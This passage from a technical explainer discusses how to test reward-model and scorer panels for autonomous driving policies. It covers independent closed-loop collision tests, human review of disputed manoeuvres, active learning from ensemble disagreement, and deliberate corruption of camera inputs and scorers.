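Luo and colleagues trained driving models, but reward models have the same problem with events missing from their training data. If five reward models are trained on logs without hidden pedestrians, nothing in those logs shows that the space behind a parked van is dangerous. Their scores for such a scene might differ because it is unfamiliar, or all five might score it as an ordinary street.

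### Independent collision tests

A collision test can catch errors that a panel misses if the test uses information the panel lacked. In a simulator, for example, the test can use the true position of every vehicle, even one that the car's detector misses. The test should run in closed loop, because a plan that looks safe in a recorded scene can lead the car into a situation that the recording never contained. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating scores from recorded scenes only as supporting evidence.

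Rare hazards need their own tests. *LaWanle* (2026) cites results on 28 kinds of safety-critical events, where the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Policies that scored better on recorded scenes did not reliably do better on these events.

There is some evidence that a good simulator can predict results on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving policy in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. Both gave the same ranking for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. The comparison covered only six versions from one developer, so we can't tell how well this would work for very different policies or for hazards missing from the simulator's training data.

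A test also stops being independent once a system uses it to choose its answers. Fu and colleagues used the true PDM score, which a car on the road doesn't have, to pick the best of six plans. This raised results by 0.90 to 1.34 points out of 100, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier methods.

### Human review of disputed manoeuvres

Human reviewers can notice that a car is on the wrong side of the road even if no scorer checks for it. Reviewers should see the manoeuvres that the scorers disagree about and a random sample of those they agree on. Reviewing only the disagreements would save time, but it would miss a merge that every scorer wrongly approves.

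The evidence for choosing training examples by how much the scorers disagree is weak. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which language reward models learned no better from examples chosen by an ensemble's uncertainty than from random ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members started from the same language model.

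Labelling the robot's own planned movements improved results more than any other remedy Bakshi and Bose tried. A driving version would ask people to compare merges that the current policy favours instead of more merges from old logs. People would then focus on plans that the scorers may be overrating, even when the scorers agree.

A less demanding remedy uses 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans to estimate the reward model's error and limits the search accordingly. It was the safest method tested, but on two tasks it achieved 86–94% of the return of the policy that copied demonstrations, so the robot would have done slightly better without any search. It also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person ranking the plans.

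### Deliberate corruption

Engineers can also damage an input on purpose and measure how the driving changes. Fu and colleagues blurred and darkened the camera images fed to existing driving models. AutoVLA's PDM score fell by 7.2 points on average, and the larger ReCogDrive model's fell by 1.1. Scorers that all read the same blurred image could also fail together, although this experiment tested only driving policies.

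Training on damaged images helped, but mostly with the kinds of damage included. When a ReCogDrive model learned to imitate human driving from clean, blurred and dark images, the points it lost to blur and darkness fell from 2.20 to 0.38. It also handled motion blur better, but barely improved on image noise or heavy compression. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the PDM score then undid some of the benefit, increasing the loss by 0.46 points. With blurred images, the policy kept pursuing progress at the expense of its safety margin.

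Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a second program to corrupt a simulated car's observations. It had a limited number of attacks, so it had to save them for the most dangerous moments, when a mistake could cause a crash. The car trained against this program collided in 3.67% of episodes under the standard test conditions, 46.1% less often than the baselines. This suggests that a few well-timed errors are useful in training.

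Both experiments corrupt the car's observations rather than a scorer. To test a panel directly, engineers could make one scorer overrate tight merges, train a policy with the panel, and count collisions in a separate simulator. They could then give the same error to two scorers, and eventually to all of them, to find how many corrupted scorers each aggregation rule can tolerate. Once every scorer has the error, engineers could detect the damage only from the separate collision count.
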